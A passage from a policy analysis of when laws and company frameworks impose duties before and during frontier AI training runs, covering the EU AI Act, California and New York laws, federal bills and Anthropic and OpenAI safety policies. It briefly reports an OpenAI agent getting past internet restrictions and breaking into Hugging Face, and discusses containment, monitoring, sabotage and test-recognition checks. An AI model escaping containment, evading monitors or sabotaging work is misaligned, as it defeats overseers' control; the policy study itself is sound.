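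The duties that start earliest are light. No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to get permission for a training run.

### The EU's notification duty

The EU's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Checking this requires testing the model, so the article also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The count includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data.

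Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The reason, according to Recital 112 in the Act's explanatory preamble, is that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computation in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold.

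Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, developers should make this estimate before the main pre-training run begins. They can calculate it from the hardware and its running time, or from the size of the model and the amount of data. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%. For example, a developer might plan to use 50,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, the run will use about 1.7×10^26 operations. That is 17 times the threshold of 10^25, so a 30% error would not bring the run below it. The run would pass the threshold on its sixth day, but the two weeks for notifying the Commission start when the developer knows the plan. In the hypothetical timeline, where pre-training starts in January, the Commission would hear about the run around December.

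At this point, a developer can use a capability forecast only to argue that its model should leave the systemic-risk class. Article 52 lets the developer argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the computation used. The guidelines accept forecast benchmark results as support, as well as actual ones. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

The substantive duties are in Article 55, which requires developers to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article sets no starting date, but recital 97 states that the duties for general-purpose models should apply once a model is on the market. On that reading, the hypothetical developer would notify the Commission in December but have no binding duty to secure the weights until it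 released the model the following autumn. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them.

### Forecasts in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) partly fills this gap. Developers sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

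Signatories must have a written safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. In it they define tiers of risk, based at least partly on capability, and describe the safeguards each tier would need. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. This is a capability forecast, but it covers their future models in general rather than a particular training run.

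The framework must also set "trigger points" for lighter tests throughout the model's life. A signatory can define these by time, training computation, stage of development or other measures. Under the code, it also chooses the spacing, so it could test at every fourfold rise in computation or only at the end of each stage, provided it can justify the choice.

Under the code, signatories must consider the expected capabilities of their models, as well as the current ones, when they decide which attackers their security should withstand. If they can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before continuing development. The code also requires a safety margin but gives no figure for it.

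The security commitment covers the whole life of the model, which starts, under the Commission's guidelines, with the main pre-training run. Signatories may introduce the measures in stages as the model grows more capable. But the code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are freely available for download. An early checkpoint will normally qualify for this exemption, so in practice the duty begins when the new model overtakes the best open one. The developer can find that date by testing checkpoints, but if its safeguards take six months to build, it has to predict the date in advance.

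### Models that stay inside the company

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside its scope, so incidents in a developer's own test environment may not be covered. The text gives this view considerable support, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the Act defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market.

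The opposite view relies partly on recital 97. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Article 55 also refers to risks from the development of a model, and the notification duty would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. The Commission's guidelines support a middle position, since they treat internal use as placing the model on the market if that use is essential to a customer product.

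The wider reading is fairly persuasive for a model the developer intends to sell, because the Act clearly expects contact with the Commission during training. It is weaker for a model that will never leave the company. A recital can help interpret an article of EU law but cannot override it. A developer that used its strongest model only to automate its own research would have a good argument that the Act did not apply, at least until that work became essential to something it sold.

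### The lapsed US reporting rules

The United States briefly required developers to report training runs in advance. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful models or showing an intent to develop them. The companies had to report their current and planned training, how they secured it, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests.

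The order defined the models it covered as those that showed high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that could easily be modified to do so. Until the department wrote technical criteria, though, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences.

In September 2024, the department proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. The hypothetical developer would have reported its January run the previous October. The proposal did not require companies to predict what a model could do or to adopt safeguards.

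President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never adopted the rule.

### California's exemption for models predicted to be safe

California's SB 1047 is the clearest attempt so far to attach legal consequences to a capability forecast. The first version, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others that could be expected to perform about as well. It required developers to decide before training a new model whether they could make a "positive safety determination". They could make one only if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, while leaving a reasonable margin for safety and allowing for later modifications to the model. Hazardous capabilities included making mass-casualty weapons much easier to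 build and enabling cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

A developer could qualify if, for example, it expected the new model to perform worse on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be safe. It then certified its reasons for the determination to a new state office under penalty of perjury.

Strict duties applied before training unless the developer could predict that they were unnecessary. A developer that could not make this determination had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down fully and adopt a written safety protocol. It also could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it would test the model and could then claim the exemption.

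Amendments in the spring renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". They also changed the standard, requiring a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability.

Either standard would have been hard to meet for a model near the threshold. In the invented scaling example, the forecast for the finished model ranged from 25% to 92% and the legal threshold was 60%, so the developer could not honestly have ruled out the model crossing it. The exemption would mostly have helped developers whose models were clearly weaker than existing ones.

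These drafts also allowed for honest mistakes. A developer that made a "good faith error" about the exemption would still count as complying with the rules on claiming it if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the duties it had skipped.

The clause gave developers a reason to admit mistakes, but it did not explain how to distinguish an honest error from a careless one. The 30 days ran from the end of training, so a developer that discovered a dangerous ability two months later could not have met the deadline. The remedy also came too late to protect the weights during training, because a developer that wrongly claimed the exemption would have completed the whole run without the required security.

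The State Assembly removed the exemption that summer. The final bill applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, based on cloud-computing prices at the start of training. It required developers of every such model to have security, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol in place before training began. Developers no longer had to forecast a model's capabilities to find out whether these duties applied, but a forecast still affected how much they had to do. The bill required security "appropriate in light of the risks" of the model, and a developer can only predict those risks before training the model.

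Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected to its computation trigger rather than to the duties before training as such. He argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

### What the state laws require

A year later, Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model and has used, or "intends to use", more than 10^26 operations. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

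A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company will identify dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of using its models internally. The company must also send summaries of its assessments of these internal risks to the state, normally every three months. It must publish a report for each new model by the day of release.

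The trigger works differently for newcomers and established companies. A newcomer comes under the law on the day it starts a large enough run, based only on how much computation the run is predicted to use. An established company is already a frontier developer because of its earlier models, so it must have its framework and security practices in place before the next run starts, whatever it expects the new model to do. This avoids the timing problem for the companies most likely to build a dangerous model.

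The content of the duty is weak because SB 53 sets no minimum level of security and leaves the capability thresholds to the developer. A company can therefore comply by promising little and doing only that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate scaling policy. He takes this as evidence that companies will give the state one document and run their business by another.

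*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will have consequences across the United States and abroad. New York has already followed California's model. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required newcomers to have a written safety protocol before training a model that, "if completed as planned", would make them large developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended text largely adopts SB 53's definitions and duties. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

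Other states have added ways of checking on developers. According to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States*, a guide for businesses, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, the distinctive duty in its SB 315. Because the audits happen on a fixed schedule, they can examine a developer's security during a training run without anyone having forecast what the model will do. But a run that starts and ends between two audits might get no outside attention until it is over. Connecticut's narrower law focuses on internal channels for reporting risks and on protecting whistleblowers.

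### Federal bills

No federal law in force at the start of December 2026 imposed duties on training frontier models. The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. Several bills and drafts would impose such duties, but most of their strongest powers apply at release.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is one of the more developed bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a June draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the bill on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it covers only developers training models above 10^26 operations, and that it deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan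 published an outline, but not the full text, of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Three other House members released an outline for a separate AI safety bill on the same day Trahan published hers (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

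Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, a coalition of advocacy groups sent Senate leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), calling for binding government standards and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. This would move the first check to before release, but still after the start of training.

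Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and accept regular outside reviews. The government could stop a model's release or use only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. "Foreseeable" allows for some prediction, but it is hard to imagine a risk that would count as near-term at the start of an eight-month training process.

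Two proposals would regulate AI development without requiring a forecast of a particular model's capabilities. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would license companies rather than models. An AI company would need a public charter to operate, renewable every ten years, and federal approval before releasing a high-risk system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Jayapal has published a framework but has not introduced a bill, and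 the framework does not define an AI company.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a Republican president can veto what they pass. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), mandatory rules on frontier models have support in both parties, but their scope and timing are uncertain.

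### Amodei's call for assessment before training

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed duties that begin at the start of training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation:

- Developers would assess risks, including security risks, each time they start training a new frontier model or begin to use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
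- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Developers would wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future models.
- Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

This goes further than Amodei went in June, and well beyond Anthropic's draft bill, which would let a court stop only release or use. In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and called for technical testing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes that proposal as an inspection before the product ships. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

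A risk assessment at the start of training has to be a forecast. A regulator that uses its power to block training before the run also has to predict that the model will pass the threshold. If the regulator waits until a checkpoint passes the threshold, the dangerous weights already exist. The waiting period needs no forecast because it begins after the model exists, and it gives testers time before the developer uses the model for research.

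Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the assessments and the power to block, but thinks disputes over individual decisions are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. His colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, and that it could give companies official approval for dangerous work. The poor record of capability forecasts supports the first part of this argument. But the assessments could still be useful, since a regulator could respond to an uncertain forecast by requiring more security instead of approving or forbidding the run.

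Mowshowitz welcomes audited risk reports but can't see how to specify one that an unwilling company couldn't game. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doesn't trust Anthropic to support a law that puts it into effect. He points out that the only federal bill the company had promoted was its own draft. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his priorities, and Anthropic has delayed its own next pre-training run, but no bill contains the five principles.

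### Triggers and starting dates compared

In this table, "operations" means training computation, and the status of each measure is that of early December 2026.

| Instrument and status | Trigger | First moment of duty | Use of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 (in force) | More than 10^25 operations, or equivalent capability | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will qualify | Planned computation counts; forecast test results can support a claim that the model poses no systemic risk |
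| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Classification as a model with systemic risk | Placing on the market, on the narrow reading | None required expressly |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Same class of models, for signatories | Framework within four weeks of notification; security during training once the model surpasses open ones | Developers estimate when models will reach new risk tiers and plan security for expected capability |
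| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, as an interim test | Planning of the run | Planned training had to be reported |
| Commerce Department reporting rule (never adopted) | More than 10^26 operations | Up to six months before the run | Planned computation only |
| California SB 1047, early drafts (superseded) | More than 10^26 operations or similar expected performance | Before training | A forecast of safety brought an exemption |
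| California SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Before training | Expected computation and cost; expected risk affected the level of security |
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Start of training for newcomers; continuous for established developers | Intended computation only |
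| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Largely as in SB 53 | Largely as in SB 53 | Largely as in SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Being a covered developer | Yearly audit date | None needed for the audit |
| FRONTIER Act (pending, under revision) | Training above 10^26 operations | Depends on the unpublished new text | Depends on the unpublished new text |
| Anthropic's draft bill (not introduced) | Size of developer and model; near-term catastrophic risk for blocking | Regular reviews; blocking at release or use | Foreseeable near-term harm |
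| Amodei's five principles (proposal) | Start of training or internal use of a new frontier model | Start of training | Risk assessment has to rest on a forecast |

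## What have developers required of themselves before and during training?

No law in force requires developers to ask permission to train a model, so those that held back frontier training runs in 2026 chose to do so. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that under all three policies, the company would test for dangerous abilities during training and before and after deployment, and would halt development if its safeguards could not manage the risks.

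The companies have since loosened or removed several of these rules. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training in 2026 to improve safety, Anthropic nine months after it dropped its pledge to halt.

### Test intervals and margins in the first policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind first tied testing to increases in effective compute. OpenAI would test at least once for every twofold increase, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post that summarised the beta version. Anthropic would test at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning.

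The difference matters most late in a run, because each interval is a multiple of all the computation used so far. If the hypothetical developer tests its model on the last day of a four-month pre-training run, the previous test could have been two months earlier under OpenAI's rule and 100 days earlier under Google DeepMind's. The last column of the table shows how far below the dangerous level the alarm would have to be set if post-training later added a fivefold gain.

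| First policy | Test at every | Longest wait before a test on the last day | Alarm level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023) | 2-fold rise | 2 months | 1/10 |
| Anthropic (2023) | 4-fold rise | 3 months | 1/20 |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | 6-fold rise | 100 days | 1/30 |

*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early online review, preferred OpenAI's interval between tests to Anthropic's. It cited research in which models acquired in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, over a fivefold rise in computation. If a dangerous ability developed over a threefold rise or less, Anthropic's tests could miss it until it had fully emerged. The argument is sound but limited, because its evidence covers only one harmless ability. Of the three developers, only Anthropic gave a figure for its safety margin, but its factor of six was too small.

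In 2023, thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gave another reason for a wide margin: the public will get more out of a model than even skilled testers did.

### Early promises to forecast and prepare

OpenAI's beta framework contained something close to a duty based on forecasts. The company would tighten its security if a model reached, or OpenAI forecast that it would reach, a "High" level of risk. If OpenAI forecast that a model would reach "Critical", the next level up, safeguards had to be ready by the time it did. In principle, this allows the requirements to apply before a model's capabilities can be measured, but OpenAI set no standard for the forecast.

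The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, required staff to forecast informally whether further training and better prompting would change the results before the next full round of tests. It also allowed up to six months of post-training improvements to accumulate between rounds, whereas the previous limit was three months.

Anthropic had also promised to prepare for each level of danger one step ahead. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had committed in 2023 to defining the next level, ASL-4, before it trained any model that needed ASL-3. The definition was to include both a capability threshold and tests for warning signs. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, its policy contained broad thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed tests. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023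 policy was outdated and pointed to its October 2024 revision. It had disclosed the change in a marked-up file linked from its list of versions, but not in the list itself.

Developers can write a test before training without a forecast or a new building, which is true of few other preparations. The promise to write tests before training lasted about a year.

### The versions in force in December 2026

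Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing the training of any model that needed stronger security than the company had, until that security was in place. Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It explained that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) adds that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

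Version 3.0 relies instead on a published roadmap of planned safety work and on Risk Reports, which Anthropic said it would publish every three to six months. Because the schedule follows the calendar, a report may come before, during or after a particular training run. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) examines, among other things, whether the company's models might sabotage its work. Part of its argument is based on expectations from experience with earlier models and from what training rewards, and the rest is based on tests of current models. Only the first kind of argument is available before a training run.

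OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* was revised in April 2025, in what appears to be its latest published version. It requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the High threshold. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The revision also drops the twofold test interval. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on whether its protections work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and advises the company's leaders, who can reject its advice.

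In the hypothetical timeline, the model crosses a threshold in mid-June and OpenAI releases it in the autumn. OpenAI's safeguards would be due at release if the threshold were High, but in mid-June if it were Critical. OpenAI could meet the Critical rule only by forecasting the crossing or by testing a checkpoint at the right moment. The 2025 text applies the duty to a model that "reaches" the threshold and no longer attaches it to a forecast.

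OpenAI has said this framework no longer fits. In August 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported that the company was rewriting it because OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023. OpenAI said it was already building safeguards earlier in development and applying tougher ones as it scaled up post-training. No finished rewrite seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, is looser about timing, stating that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including development.

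Google DeepMind also moved away from fixed intervals. Under the versions of its policy published in 2025, it tests its strongest models regularly and sets alerts below each threshold, but the policy states no multiple of effective compute at which testing is due. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of the three companies, quotes the next step, in which company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan after a model reaches an alert. The policy does not specify what must happen to a training run after an alert and leaves that to the response plan. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

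| | Anthropic, version 3 | OpenAI, 2025 version | Google DeepMind, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| When assessments are due | Risk Reports every three to six months | Before deployments that might cross a threshold | Regularly |
| Safety margin | No fixed figure | No fixed figure | Alerts below the threshold, no fixed figure |
| Forecast for a planned model | Not required | Not required | Not required |
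| Safeguards due before training continues | No general pledge to halt | Only at the Critical level | Set by the response plan after an alert |

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had raised the standards it requires before training its next generation of models. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Dario Amodei as saying the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

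Mathur lists Anthropic's preparations. The company set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It was also improving its pre-training data and checking significant new algorithms for safety before using them in training. If the company is not satisfied in January, it will extend the delay.

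These steps came early enough to protect the first checkpoint and to change the pre-training data. None of them depended on a test of the new model or on a published prediction that it would cross a particular threshold. Anthropic applied the higher standard to the whole next generation of models, much as it did with ASL-3 in 2025.

Six weeks is half the time Anthropic took to introduce ASL-3, so the delay was only long enough to finish work that was already well under way. It is still a bigger setback than it sounds. Amodei pointed out that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.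 UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei expected to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The best outside evidence is Anthropic's earlier statement to investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing, that it had delayed a pre-training run "for more than a month" to protect its weights. The essay takes this as a sign that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

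The essay also notes that product releases continued on schedule through the autumn. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains any model that advances the frontier, during which its researchers may use the model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

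### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages. In research, the company trains and tests the model in closed environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment, people outside the company get access. A model must pass a safety review to advance to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026).

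At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether its combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. During research, the company doesn't yet trust the model's alignment, so it mainly has to show that the model can't escape and that staff would notice if it tried. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. Before employees can use the model, OpenAI needs more evidence that the model behaves as intended, because it may then have access to the company's code, messages and infrastructure.

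A review before internal deployment covers internal use, which policies that apply only at release miss. But the weights already exist by then, and OpenAI still has to guard them if the model fails the review. According to thezvi, when OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, it planned to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning.

Some of the outside scrutiny of these reviews is optional. OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, under the oversight of a board committee. Two days earlier it had signed agreements with four independent groups, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine models during training and internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes their access to checkpoints, training data and staff. Apollo will have a team of six at the company for four months and will publish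 two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz chose "somewhat" because this is less than the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September.

### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on safety-critical industries to define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying the idea before deployment, arguing that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because the unexpected behaviour of each new generation of models makes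 it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines cover several kinds of evidence:

- The team reviews its training data and its automatic scoring, so that the run doesn't reward a model for cheating.
- It measures the model's alignment and checks whether the model recognises tests, with results at which the run must stop.
- It shows that it has tried to break its own containment and that its monitoring would catch a serious problem.
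- It writes down the remaining risks and any dissent, including accounts of how the run might go wrong.

According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto the training run. The run's managers would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time.

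In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it trained and tested smaller ones "to assess model behavior, validate our safeguards, and establish more evidence of alignment", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It started the large run on 28 August. This is an unusually clear example of a developer using small runs to decide whether a large one may go ahead, instead of only to predict its loss. But OpenAI hasn't shown that good behaviour in a small run predicts good behaviour in a large one.

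The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* stresses that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In the hypothetical timeline, the developer would produce a complete base model in the four months before the first safety case was due in May. The guidelines also mostly cover whether the model will misbehave and whether the company could stop it, with much less on whether a thief or a user could do harm with it. A developer would need a capability forecast to assess that risk.

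Mowshowitz welcomed the list but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a much more intelligent system. He was wary of any argument that relies on listing known risks. He wanted attempted misconduct to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocked it, and he wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes too.

OpenAI presented the guidelines in September as early thinking, and by 18 November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

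### What the practices prove

Duties before and during training are workable, at least for a rich developer that chooses them. Anthropic postponed a run by six weeks, and OpenAI stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. OpenAI's September pause, after an agent got past its internet restrictions, lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays, and Help Net Security reported that its expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computation used by the monitored activity. Both companies still kept releasing models. A lawmaker can reasonably conclude that a short delay before training, or a review partway through it, would not destroy a leading developer's business.

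The same record gives much weaker support for relying on written company rules. Anthropic removed its pledge to halt and later delayed a run anyway. OpenAI removed its twofold test interval, then went beyond its published framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Written policies were therefore a poor guide to what either company did, which was sometimes less than it had promised and sometimes more. These practices also don't show what an unwilling company would do, or whether a regulator could tell a real review from paperwork.

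Critics argue that companies abandon voluntary commitments when they become expensive, and the policies support this argument. By early 2026, all three made some of the company's commitments conditional on its rivals. Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead. OpenAI's 2025 revision allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 version that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

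Anthropic defended its change by arguing that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is a serious argument, because a pause by one company doesn't protect anyone from a model trained by another. But it doesn't justify removing every duty, since writing dangerous-capability tests before training, or keeping checkpoints on a few monitored systems, delays a company much less than pausing does.

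Competition can sometimes raise standards. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a company's good practices attract recruits and its rivals copy those practices. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. OpenAI partly adopted embedded evaluators after Anthropic had promised to do so, which fits this account. But companies can also draw opposite conclusions about the same risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI's August pause came days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough for it to continue. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

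Developers now largely agree that their own policies are not enough. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's view that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". OpenAI makes a similar argument from its own pause in training. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. Common standards would let companies keep building stronger models without penalising the more careful ones. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set capability limit.

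Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. A shared rule would address the complaint that cautious developers fall behind their competitors, but established companies would help write it. Asianet Newsable reports that critics worry tighter regulation could restrict competition and give those companies more influence over the standards. A joint body also can't bind a developer that doesn't join, and OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

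## How could a law be triggered by predicted capability?

A legal trigger is the fact that makes a duty apply. If the duty has to begin before a training run, the trigger must be something people already know by then or can predict. At least five designs are possible, and they differ mainly in what somebody has to predict and how well a regulator can check the prediction.

| Trigger | What somebody must predict | Can a regulator check it before the run? |
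|---|---|---|
| Planned computation | How much computation the run will use | Yes, from the hardware and the plan |
| Size of the company | At most, this year's spending | Yes, from accounts and budgets |
| Filed capability forecast | What the finished model will be able to do | Only by examining the method |
| Limit on pre-training loss | The loss when pre-training ends | Partly, from proxy runs |
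| Outside risk forecast | The chance of a specified disaster | Only from the forecasters' record on other questions |

### Planned computation

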